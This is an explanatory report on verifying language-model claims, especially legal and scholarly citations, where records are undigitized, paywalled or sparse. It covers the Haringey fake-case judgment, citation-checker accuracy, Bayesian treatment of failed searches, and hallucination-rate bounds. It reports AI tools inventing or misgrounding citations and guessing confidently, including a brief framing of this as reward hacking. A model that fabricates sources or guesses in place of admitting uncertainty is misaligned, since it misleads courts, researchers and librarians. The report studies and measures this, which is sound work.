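# Checking AI Claims Where Records Are Sparse or Undigitized

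## What it means to check a model's claim against a record

Large language models learn from large collections of text to produce fluent writing, and some of what they write is false. A false sentence usually reads as smoothly as a true one, so to tell them apart a reader has to compare them with an outside record, such as a law report, a patient registry, a statute or a newspaper archive. Judges, journal reviewers, fact-checkers and automatic tools all make some version of this comparison. It works only where a trustworthy record exists and the checker can get access to it. For many courts, health systems and languages, the record is incomplete, on paper, behind a paywall or missing. The rate at which models make errors is therefore different from the rate at which anyone catches them.

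### One citation, followed through a check

In August 2024, lawyers for a homeless man with kidney disease went to the High Court in London over Haringey council's failure to give him temporary housing while it reviewed his case. In their written grounds, they said that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 requires a council to provide such housing, and cited a 2020 decision, *R (El Gendi) v Camden* [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). The High Court's later judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) describes what the council's lawyers found when they looked up that decision.

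A checker first splits the passage into single claims, because a sentence can be partly true. This passage contains four: that a case called *El Gendi* exists, that it bears the number given, that the court in it found a breach of statutory duty, and that section 188(3) imposes the duty. The checker then searches for each claim in a trusted body of records. No case called *El Gendi* turned up in the National Archives, which keeps a public database of court judgments, or anywhere else. The number belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. Next, the checker compares the text found with the claim. Section 188(3) provides that a council "may" secure accommodation, but the grounds described an obligation. Finally, the checker marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. The case name is not found, and so is the supposed ruling, since there is no text to compare it with.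 The number and the reading of the statute are contradicted. The grounds also cited *ex parte Doody*, a 1994 authority. Ritchie (2025) accepted it as a valid case in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, the first judgment on the affair, so a check of its existence would return "supported".

The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the passage, and nobody has established that a model wrote this one. The barrister who drafted it denied using AI for her research, though she later acknowledged that she might have picked up AI-generated summaries from web searches. The High Court concluded that either she had included the fake citations deliberately or her denial was untrue, and it left the matter to her regulator.

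Software can follow the same order. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a program for scientific manuscripts that extracts each claim carrying a citation, checks the reference details and fetches the cited paper, locates the relevant passages, and predicts a verdict with an explanation. The program fetches open-access papers, so a paywall can stop it at the second stage.

### What counts as a hallucination

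Researchers use the word "hallucination" for two faults in a model's statements. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) applies it both to statements that are wrong about the world and to statements that are unfaithful to a reference text, such as an article a user has asked the model to summarise. An answer can have one fault without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text.

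*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines "hallucination" more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it was given. It treats false claims about the world as a separate problem, factuality. Under this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has hosted them since. The paper separates the two problems because judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial.

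Judging hallucination only against the training data is reasonable for someone building a benchmark, but it suits a person relying on the answer less well. A nurse who asks for the current treatment guideline and gets a superseded one is misinformed, even if the answer is faithful to the training data. She needs the outside authority that this narrower definition leaves out. For checking claims against records, it is therefore more useful to define a hallucination as a fluent, plausible statement by a language model that is false or that its source does not support.

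Bang and colleagues point out that unfaithfulness to a supplied text is generally easy to verify because the text is at hand. Anyone who can read both can compare a summary with its article, even in a country with no digital archive. To check a statement about the world, however, a checker has to look for a record.

### Does the record exist, and does it support the claim?

When a model cites a source for a claim, the checker has to determine whether the cited record exists and whether its text supports the claim.

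A fabricated record is a cited case, paper, statute or archive item that does not exist. Annotators for *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set of scientific references, checked for fabricated references by hand. They searched scholarly databases, publishers' sites, Google Scholar and institutional repositories, then compared the title, authors, venue, year and identifier with what they found. All of these details need comparing because a false citation can contain a real identifier. *El Gendi* carried a genuine number, so a checker who searched for that number and stopped at the first hit would have accepted the citation. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) calls a scholarly entry of this kind a chimeric reference, meaning one that combines plausible details, some from real publications, to describe a publication that does not exist. İlter audited the reference lists of 50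 survey papers on language models and found nine chimeric references, two of which carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted.

Clerical errors also produce wrong numbers, so a checker needs a way to tell them from fabrications. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a faulty detail as an ordinary error if it still points to the intended work, but counts the citation as a fabrication if the detail identifies a different real work. The *El Gendi* citation is a fabrication by this test.

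Checking whether a record supports a claim takes longer than checking whether the record exists, because someone has to read it. The 2025 High Court judgment also dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant, Hamad Al-Haroun, admitted that his citations came from AI tools, legal search engines and online sources. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. Checking only for existence would have missed the problems with many of the others, which cited real cases that did not contain the quotations attributed to them, did not support the point, or had nothing to do with the application.

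Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call a citation misgrounded when the source is real but does not support the statement. They asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered a real case whose opinion was written by someone else. The vendor had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues count misgrounded answers as hallucinations and think them potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a user has to open the source, read it and judge its authority to find the error. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) examines the same problem in scientific papers, where much of the recent alarm has been about invented references.

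Restricted access makes this second question harder to answer than the first. A catalogue entry or a free abstract is often enough to establish whether a paper exists, but checking whether page 14 supports the sentence that cites it requires the full text.

### Measuring a check

A reference corpus is the body of trusted records against which someone checks a claim. For English law, the High Court listed the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Coverage is the share of real records that the searched corpus contains, so a database with 600 of a court's 1,000 judgments has 60 per cent coverage. A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training models or checking their output. Quechua, which several million people speak in the Andes, is an example.

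İlter's audit provides figures for the remaining terms, though it checked references rather than answers. An automated first pass looked up 9,012 scholarly references in four publication indexes. It flagged as possible fabrications those it could not find and those whose identifier belonged to another work. İlter then reviewed the doubtful entries with help from an AI assistant and classified 13 as fabricated.

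| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Not shown to be fabricated | 44 | 8,955 | 8,999 |
| All references | 49 | 8,963 | 9,012 |

Sensitivity is the share of false answers that a check flags, here 5 of 13, or 38 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of true answers that a check wrongly flags, here 44 of 8,999, or about 0.5 per cent. The undetected error rate is the share of all answers that are false but pass the check, here 8 of 9,012, or 0.09 per cent. All three figures are accurate only if the review found every fabrication. The review covered only the 326 doubtful entries and did not recheck the 8,645 references that the first pass had verified, so the real sensitivity may be lower than 38 per cent.

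A simple identity ties the error rate to the errors that get through:

undetected error rate = error rate × (1 − sensitivity)

If a share *e* of *N* answers is false, there are *eN* false answers. A check with sensitivity *s* flags *s* × *eN* of them and misses (1 − *s*) × *eN*. Dividing the misses by *N* gives *e*(1 − *s*), the share of all answers that are false and unflagged. In the audit, this is 0.144 per cent times 0.615, which gives 0.089 per cent, or 8 in 9,012, as before.

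A model can make fewer errors about one country than another and still leave more of them undetected, because the undetected error rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that checkers miss. Suppose a model errs in 10 per cent of its answers about one country's law, and good records let checkers catch nine in ten of those errors. The undetected error rate is 1 per cent. If the model errs in only 5 per cent of its answers about a second country, but poor records let checkers catch only three in ten, the undetected error rate is 3.5 per cent. Most studies measure only error rates, which aren't enough to determine where more errors go undetected.

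Good records make high sensitivity possible, but sensitivity in real use also depends on whether anyone runs the check. If people check half of a model's answers and their method catches 80 per cent of the false ones they check, the working sensitivity is 40 per cent. The law centre that instructed the barrister in the Haringey case did not routinely verify counsel's citations, so that stage of review had a sensitivity of about zero for fabricated cases, even though an excellent free database was easily accessible. Mocan and colleagues report that journal reviewers, short of time, also rarely verify whether cited sources support the claims.

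Coverage enters the identity through sensitivity, but how it does so depends on how the checker treats a result of "not found". Accepting records that can't be found lets fabrications through, while rejecting them also rejects genuine records that the search doesn't cover.

### Ways a record can be out of reach

Some events were never recorded. Ritchie gave the first Haringey judgment aloud on 3 April 2025, and the public can look it up because somebody transcribed it and the court released the approved text on 30 April. If nobody writes down an oral ruling or registers a death, there is no record to find, however good the search technology becomes.

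Other records exist only on paper, perhaps as a single copy in a court registry or a hospital basement. A checker can still settle the claim, but must travel to see the record or write to a clerk who may not answer. Scanning makes the trip unnecessary, but a scan is a picture of a page, so a word search can't find its text until someone runs text-recognition software. That software does worst with handwriting, faded print and scripts that its developers neglected.

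Other records are digital but for sale. ICLR, which publishes the official Law Reports, asks readers to subscribe or register on its page for *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025), and allows registered users three law reports a month. The National Archives publishes the judgment itself for free. In that case, the High Court gave little weight to the suggestion that the barrister's chambers lacked textbooks and subscriptions, because she could have searched the National Archives' free site or gone to the law library of her Inn of Court. The same excuse would be much stronger in a country where the only usable law reports are for sale.

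A record may also be free, digital and searchable, but in a language the checker cannot read. Machine translation helps, but the checker must then trust a second piece of software, and the translation is likely to be weakest in low-resource languages, where checkers need it most.

### Models that search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and legal publishers connect models to their own databases. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents that seem relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with it. Magesh and colleagues tested three such legal tools on just over 200 queries. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of them, less often than GPT-4 did without a database. They came out between October 2023 and January 2024, so those percentages are not a reliable guide to current products.

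The causes behind them are less dated. A system can fetch a document that resembles the question but comes from the wrong jurisdiction or decade, or it can fetch the right one and misread it. Naboulsi points out that access to a corpus does not guarantee retrieval of the right case. Stronger models can reduce both faults, but even with a search engine they cannot fetch records that nobody has put online, such as a ledger kept in a registry. Paid databases are available to those who can afford a licence.

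A web search can also return a false record. *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), an article on the news site Bot Mutiny, describes a decision by the Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutor for England and Wales, to continue a case against a boy over something he allegedly did at the age of 11. The prosecutor's written record of 21 April 2026 referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, which does not exist. According to the Guardian, the citation is understood to have come from an AI summary in a web search; the judgment does not mention AI. The boy's lawyers discovered the false citation only after the service disclosed the record on 7 October, and the court held that the error made no difference to the outcome of his challenge. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks such errors in the United Kingdom, has listed 101, some only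 suspected or disputed. He told the Guardian that the real number may be far higher because many lower-court decisions are never published.

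## What a failed search proves and what it costs

When a checker looks up a citation and finds nothing, the record may not exist, or the search may have missed it. Which explanation is more likely depends on how common fabricated citations are and what share of real records the searched corpus contains. These two quantities also determine how many citations the checker must then search for by hand, which usually takes the most work.

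### From "not found" to a probability

Let *f* be the share of citations that are fabricated and *c* the coverage of the corpus. Out of *N* citations, *fN* are fabricated and (1 − *f*)*N* are real. Suppose for now that the search always finds a real record if the corpus contains it, and never finds a fabricated one. The search then fails for all *fN* fabricated citations. It also fails for the real records that the corpus lacks, of which there are (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)*N*. Dividing the fabricated citations by all the failures gives the probability that a citation is fabricated, given that a search did not find it:

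P(fabricated, given not found) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − c))

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect of a failed search. If *f* is the probability of fabrication before the search, the odds of fabrication are *f* to (1 − *f*). A failed search multiplies those odds by 1/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the coverage. The multiplier is 50 at 98 per cent coverage but only about 1.7 at 40 per cent, where the checker learns little from the search.

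The table shows this calculation for 100 citations, 10 of them fabricated. The inputs here and in the later worked examples are illustrative, not measured.

| Per 100 citations | Coverage 98% | Coverage 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated and not found | 10 | 10 |
| Real but not found | 1.8 | 54 |
| All failed searches | 11.8 | 64 |
| Chance that a failed search means fabrication | 85% | 16% |

A checker who calls every citation they can't find a fake is right most of the time when coverage is good, but when coverage is poor, the same checker wrongly rejects 54 real citations while catching 10 fake ones.

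The first version of *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a study of legal citations, checked a model's citations to statutes against a sparse index and reported that 13 to 21 per cent were hallucinated. For one system, all 54 distinct citations that the index flagged named real statute articles. The first version interpreted this as evidence of a cautious check that flags too much but misses nothing. The revised version withdraws that interpretation because the experiment had not tested whether the check missed fabrications. A denser index flagged only four citations. Two were fabricated, one was a real article missing from the index, and the fourth remained unresolved.

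The other input, *f*, has changed since chatbots arrived. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at the Michigan State University Libraries, says that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain a citation someone sent her existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get hold of. If *f* is 1 per cent, a failed search at 40 per cent coverage means less than a 2 per cent chance of fabrication, and even at 98 per cent coverage the chance is only about a third. It therefore made sense to keep looking. As *f* rises, the same failed search means a higher chance of fabrication, and the librarian has more reason to stop.

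### Searches that miss real records

A search can fail even when the corpus contains the record, because someone misspelled a name or a program misread a reference. If the search finds only a share *r* of the records that the corpus holds, then *c* in the formula becomes *rc*. At 98 per cent coverage, the chance that a citation the search doesn't find is fabricated is 85 per cent if the search finds every record in the corpus, but 48 per cent if it finds nine in ten.

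İlter published an error of this kind and then corrected it. The January 2026 version of the audit of 50 survey papers reported that 17 per cent of their citations led to no existing work. When the program extracted references from PDF files, it often lost the space between an identifier and the text after it. It then looked up the joined string, found nothing and recorded the identifier as invented. The later audit automatically verified 652 of the 939 citations first classified as "phantoms" as real works. Another 208 matched no reference in the papers and were probably fragments of tables and captions. None of the 939 was a fabrication. The corrected rate is 0.14 per cent.

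Current tools still make errors of this kind. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems such as a wrong title, the wrong authors or an identifier that did not resolve.

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
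|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |

Problem references made up 32 per cent of the test set, and HalRef's flags were right 31 per cent of the time, so a reference it flagged was no more likely to have a problem than one picked at random. RefChecker missed only one problem reference but also flagged half of the sound ones. It therefore performs like a perfect search of a corpus with about 50 per cent coverage, even though it consults five large databases. If only 10 per cent of the references had problems, about 18 per cent of RefChecker's flags would be right. The test is small, and the tools might do better on other document formats. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty PDF extraction, incomplete database records and limited coverage,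 and they recommend checking every flag by hand.

A search's failure rate can be estimated without determining whether each reference is real. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched large scholarly indexes for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Until late 2022, a roughly stable share of references went unmatched because of formatting faults or works missing from the indexes. They treated this share as the search's ordinary failure rate, equivalent to 1 − *rc*, and counted only the later excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv, a site for biology preprints, to 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which holds working papers in social science and law. The method estimates *f* for a whole collection but cannot show whether a particular reference is real. It also requires years of searchable documents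 from before 2023, which a court with paper files does not have.

Coverage has to be measured against the records people cite. A corpus that holds 40 per cent of a court's judgments might contain most of the cases lawyers cite, if its editors chose the important ones, or very few, if it starts in 2015 and lawyers rely on older cases.

### Searches that find false ones

The formula also assumes that a search never finds a fabricated record. If it does find a share *g* of them, the fabrications left among the failed searches shrink to *f*(1 − *g*), and the full expression is

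P(fabricated, given not found) = f(1 − g) / (f(1 − g) + (1 − f)(1 − rc))

İlter's audit shows how large this effect can be. The first pass missed eight of the 13 fabrications, whose titles resembled those of real works, so *g* was 8/13 and only 10 per cent of the flags were right. If the pass had caught all 13 with the same number of false alarms, 23 per cent of the flags would have been right.

The larger harm is that a false hit ends the check. Suppose *f* is 10 per cent and the search returns a false hit for a fifth of the fabrications. Two false citations in every 100 then pass as verified, and nobody searches for them by hand. A hit is also less reassuring in a thin corpus, because fewer true hits make the false ones a larger share of the total. Here, about 2 per cent of hits are fabrications at 98 per cent coverage, and about 5 per cent at 40 per cent coverage.

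False records can enter the databases themselves. In June 2023 a New York judge sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing invented cases, and attached one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the opinion as an example. *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a blog post from the University of North Carolina's law library, reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then loaded the full text of the fake case and linked the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. Within days the publishers had replaced the text with an image. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, to describe the danger of invented cases.

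That correction was possible because the fake was notorious and the publishers acted on it. Scholarly indexes take in far more material. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles on Google Scholar that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists. Their own procedure accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title, so a fabricated title can pass once enough authors have copied it.

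### The cost of following up

Every citation needs a database search, which costs *s*. Each one that the search does not find also needs a manual search, which costs *m* and might mean reading printed volumes or writing to a court registry. Under the original assumptions, the expected cost per citation is

s + [f + (1 − f)(1 − c)] · m

Suppose a database search takes one minute, a manual search takes two hours, and 10 per cent of citations are fabricated. At 98 per cent database coverage, about 12 citations in 100 need a manual search, and checking all 100 takes about 25 hours. At 40 per cent coverage, 64 need a manual search, and checking all 100 takes about 130 hours. The same 10 fabrications are found in both cases, so finding each one takes about two and a half hours with good coverage and 13 hours with poor coverage.

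Faster software barely changes this. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026), which describes one of the five tools above, reports that the tool checks a whole conference paper in at most 35 seconds, and in about 15 seconds on an ordinary laptop. If *s* fell to zero in the example, each citation would take one minute less, 14 minutes against 77. Nearly all the remaining time is spent on manual searches, which only better coverage or easier access to the underlying records can shorten.

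The database search can itself be expensive. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the official system for American federal court records charges by the page, and commercial legal databases routinely bill up to $100 a query. A checker who cannot pay must use a smaller free corpus, which lowers *c* and leads to more manual searches.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, used automated comparisons to pick out 464 suspicious references from 113,588 in computing education. Some were flagged because a title search had found nothing, others because the authors did not match the title. The team searched for all 464 by hand, and a second reviewer checked those without a credible record. Thirty were fabricated, about one for every 15 manual searches. By comparison, the example needs about 1.2 manual searches per fabrication at 98 per cent coverage and 6.4 at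 40 per cent. Computing education required more searches per fabrication, despite its good indexes, because fabrications there are still rare.

Few checkers can follow up every missing citation. A checker with time for 12 manual searches per 100 citations could do so at 98 per cent coverage, but at 40 per cent coverage 64 citations are missing. Twelve picked at random will include about two of the 10 fabrications, leaving 52 citations unresolved, of which about eight are fabricated and 44 are real. Accepting all 52 gives an undetected error rate of about 8 per cent. If the checker instead rejects them all, no fabrications are accepted, but 44 of the 90 real citations are rejected, a false alarm rate of 49 per cent.

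Some automatic checkers tend to reject citations they cannot find. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested language models as citation checkers and found that the weaker ones treated a case's absence from CourtListener, a free database of American opinions, as direct evidence of hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, wrongly flagged 65.9 per cent of the citations that CourtListener lacked. A stronger model may allow for gaps in the database, but someone still has to look for the case elsewhere.

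The checker can also report the 52 citations as unresolved. İlter's second audit separates "not found" from "not checked", so an unfinished lookup does not count against a reference. A judge or editor who receives this list knows which citations nobody has verified, but not which eight are false.

Choosing the 12 well would help more, but the evidence on where to look is mixed. In İlter's audit, 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two of the 50 papers, so a checker who found one fake could reasonably use the remaining searches on the same paper. Zhao and colleagues found the problem more spread out in their much larger collection, where many papers each contained a small share of unmatched references. The annotators for *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of 2,950 conference papers, saved effort by stopping work on a paper as soon as they found one fabricated citation. That is enough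 to count affected papers, but a lawyer answering an opponent's brief needs to check every citation in it.

### How librarians look for a case that may not exist

Law librarians were searching manually for cases long before chatbots, mostly for real cases with faulty citations. In *Does This Case Really Exist?* (2025), a column for the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, the law librarian Susannah Tredwell describes her method. She first assumes that the case is real and the citation is wrong. She allows for misspelled party names and missing or incorrect digits, and searches several databases (CanLII, which is free, and the commercial Lexis+ and Westlaw Canada) by both name and number. Next she looks for mentions of the case in other decisions and in commentary, which may supply another citation or show that the case is unreported. For very recent cases, which a court may not have released yet,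 she has found LinkedIn posts useful. If nothing turns up, she asks the lawyer where the citation came from.

Each step changes a different term of the formula. Trying alternative spellings raises *r*, and adding databases raises *c*. Asking about the source revises *f*, which can matter more than adding another database where coverage is poor. At 40 per cent coverage and an *f* of 10 per cent, a failed search means a 16 per cent chance of fabrication. Adding a database that raises coverage to 60 per cent would increase that chance to 22 per cent. If coverage stays at 40 per cent but the lawyer says a client sent the citation, and half of client-supplied citations are fabricated, the chance is 63 per cent. The one-half is an illustrative figure, since Tredwell says only that a client's involvement greatly increases the chance of a hallucination.

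The question also takes little time to ask, which is a reason to ask it first. *Our library team look at increasingly common enquiries*, from the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body in England and Wales, describes its librarians' search for the explanatory memorandum to an Act on behalf of an enquirer. They searched a parliamentary database, three commercial legal services, free websites, and printed materials and indexes. They learned only afterwards that a barrister had supplied the reference after using a free AI tool.

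Two of Tredwell's inferences depend on what is online. She treats several independent mentions of a case as proof that it exists. This was safe when people copied citations from real reports, but it becomes less reliable once invented citations spread from one document to another, as Zhao and colleagues found they do in scholarship. She also concludes that a case cited by a generative AI tool is a hallucination if nothing else on the internet refers to it, reasoning that the tool could not have found a case that isn't mentioned online. This assumes that the web covers every real case a chatbot could name, so that *c* in the formula is effectively 100 per cent for chatbot citations.

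That assumption is reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot and a well-published Canadian court. It is weaker if the user uploaded a scanned judgment, the tool draws on a licensed database, or the page that mentioned the case has since gone offline. A librarian who applied the same rule in a country whose judgments circulate as scans and email attachments could reject a real case.

When a search fails, a checker can sometimes still find direct evidence that a citation is wrong. The Texas State Law Library's *I can't find a case I looked up* advises readers to search for the case name alone, then the citation alone, and suggests opening the printed law reports to see which case appears at the cited volume and page. If another case is there, the citation is wrong as written, even if the library's coverage of other volumes is poor. This does not prove that the named case was invented, since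 a typing error could produce the same mismatch. The New Zealand Law Society's *AI tools for legal research* warns of mismatches like the one in *El Gendi*, and the Law Society in London found a British statutory instrument number attached to the title of a law from Malta.

Denny and colleagues classified a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches had failed and it also contained details they could show to be false. One reference gave a starting page of 974 in a conference volume where no paper begins on that page, and listed authors who had not written the paper. Requiring both conditions protects obscure but genuine works from being misclassified, but it misses fabrications with no checkable detail, so their count of 30 is a lower bound.

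Tredwell applies a similar test to dates. Canadian courts began to issue neutral citations, which identify a judgment independently of any publisher, only in the very late 1990s, so she treats an earlier date in such a citation as a sign of hallucination. A reader replied that Alberta's appeal court has neutral citations for some older cases, including *R. v. Piche*, 1979 ABCA 92, and she thanked the reader for the correction. Even when a rule is sound, a checker who doesn't know the local exceptions can reject a real record.

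### Records with only one copy

A journal article is normally listed in a table of contents, on a publisher's page and in many library catalogues, so a checker who finds none of these listings has good evidence that the article doesn't exist. Marcyk told WKAR that she cannot prove definitively that a reference does not exist, but she can say "here's where I'd expect to find it, and I'm not seeing it." A failed search for an archival letter is weaker evidence, because the letter may be listed in only one line of one inventory, or be in a box that nobody has listed item by item.

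In its *Important notice*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns users of its archives that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even the names of platforms. It adds that a failed search does not mean the ICRC is withholding information, because the citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have made the reference up. The ICRC directs users to its online catalogue, its archivists and published scholarship that cites the archives, and suggests tracing the administrative history of a doubtful reference.

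Even a genuine reference may be impossible to check for months. According to the ICRC's *Digitization of archives*, the organisation is sending series of files to an outside contractor for scanning, and readers cannot consult them in the meantime. The files on the Spanish Civil War are due back in April 2027, and no microfilm or microfiche copy exists. The inventory may still confirm that a file number is real, but anyone who needs to read a letter in the file will have to wait. The scans will not go online immediately either, because the ICRC's platform cannot yet display them.

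Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, in Scientific American, describes the burden on another institution, the Library of Virginia. The library estimates that ChatGPT generated 15 per cent of the reference questions it receives by email. This figure does not give *f*, because it is a share of questions, and only some of those questions contain invented citations to published works or unique documents. Sarah Falls, who leads the library's work with researchers, says staff find it "much harder to prove" that a one-of-a-kind record does not exist. The library plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and to disclose when a reference came from AI. It will probably also tell them that it must limit the time it spends on verification. Once that time runs out, a researcher with a genuine reference to a poorly catalogued letter gets the same answer as a researcher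 whose letter never existed.

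## Why models make more errors about thinly recorded facts

The worked examples so far assumed an error rate for the model and estimated how many of its errors a checker would catch. The error rate also depends on records, because models learn facts from written text. A thinly recorded fact is one that appears in few documents, or in none that are digital. If models get such facts wrong more often, people in places with poor records have more errors to catch and fewer records to check them against. A statistical argument implies a higher error rate for one kind of thinly recorded fact, and most tests, though not all, show a similar pattern.

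### A floor on the error rate

Developers make a chatbot by first training a base model to predict the text in a very large collection, then training it further. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model that predicts well must produce falsehoods at a certain rate, even if all the text it learned from was true. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't 
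cover facts such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

The proof starts from an estimate, devised by Alan Turing and now called Good–Turing, of how much a collection of text leaves out. The estimate is the share of all mentions in the collection that are the only mention of their fact. If you remove one of these mentions, its fact no longer appears in the collection. The estimate is therefore the share of mentions that would be new to someone who had read everything else in the collection, which makes it a good guess at how often the next document will contain a fact that the collection lacks.

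The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. If a fifth of the facts in new text would be unfamiliar, about a fifth of the statements a calibrated base model generates will be ones that were not in its training data. The model cannot distinguish which of these are true, and for every true statement about somebody's lunch there are thousands of plausible false ones. Nearly all of that fifth will therefore be false, so the error rate is close to the once-seen share.

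Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If the model learns from *N* examples, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ u − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *u* is the once-seen share, and *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance in which examples the model was trained on. The last, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small in a base model, because otherwise a simple rescaling of its probabilities would improve its predictions. They also show that some calibrated model can keep its error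 rate to about *u* + 13/√N, so nobody could prove a lower bound much higher than the once-seen share.

### A worked example

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for the person concerned. The once-seen share is then 20 per cent, so we would expect a calibrated base model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. But the bound does not guarantee this with so few examples, because its third term is 2.4, or 240 percentage points, which makes the bound far less than zero. The bound becomes useful only with much more text, as the table shows for a once-seen share of 20 per cent and perfect calibration.

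| Mentions in training (N) | Allowance for luck | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

The calculation counts mentions, not people. If the text records 1,000 people's birthdays, 200 of them once and 800 of them five times each, it contains 4,200 mentions, and the once-seen share is under 5 per cent. The errors need not concern the people mentioned once, because a model could memorise their birthdays. The calculation uses these people as a proxy for others whom the text missed altogether.

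The floor is an average over questions asked as often as the text mentions their subjects, and most of those questions are about well-known people. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people can expect a higher error rate. Kalai and Vempala extend their version of the bound to several types of fact, each with its own once-seen share, so the argument can also apply to places. If law firms and newspapers often restate one state's tenancy rules, while another state's rules appear only in the statute, the second state's rules will have the higher floor.

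Facts that exist only on paper, such as a court ruling that nobody has put online, can't appear in the training text, so they don't count toward the once-seen share. A model asked about such a fact can only guess or decline to answer.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on simple models that choose each word based only on the previous word. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often statements repeated. As the share of statements that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. That is half the rate the simplest version of the argument predicts, but the bound allows for this because miscalibration also rose. Small language models trained on invented biographies also hallucinated less when fewer biographies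 appeared only once.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately disrupted the calibration. In one small model, repeating 5 per cent of the training examples ten times cut hallucinations by roughly 40 per cent, apparently because the model became overconfident about familiar facts and strayed from them less. These experiments support the mechanism, but the models were far too small to show the size of the effect in a current chatbot.

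### Where the bound does not apply

A program that holds a fixed list of answers and replies "I don't know" to every other question never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated, so it doesn't contradict the bound. The training that turns a base model into a chatbot can also reduce false statements while worsening calibration. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that gives that reply. They propose telling the model the penalty in advance. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent confident.

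A model that searches the web does not need to have memorised a fact if the search finds it. Kalai and colleagues point out that the model still has an incentive to guess when the search does not yield a confident answer. Searches are likely to fail in this way most often for thinly recorded facts, because they draw on much the same pages as the training text.

The bound also doesn't apply to facts that follow a rule, however rarely anyone writes them down, or to most references to published articles. Kalai and Vempala reason that even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's CV, on an institution's website and in several indexes, so few papers are mentioned only once. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent article titles, and suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. The bound therefore explains fabricated journal references poorly. It may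 fit court judgments better in countries where nobody indexes or discusses most of them.

One version of the original bound, which makes weaker assumptions about how evenly unseen facts are spread, also has a technical limit. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that this version becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it.

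### Frequency and prominence in earlier models

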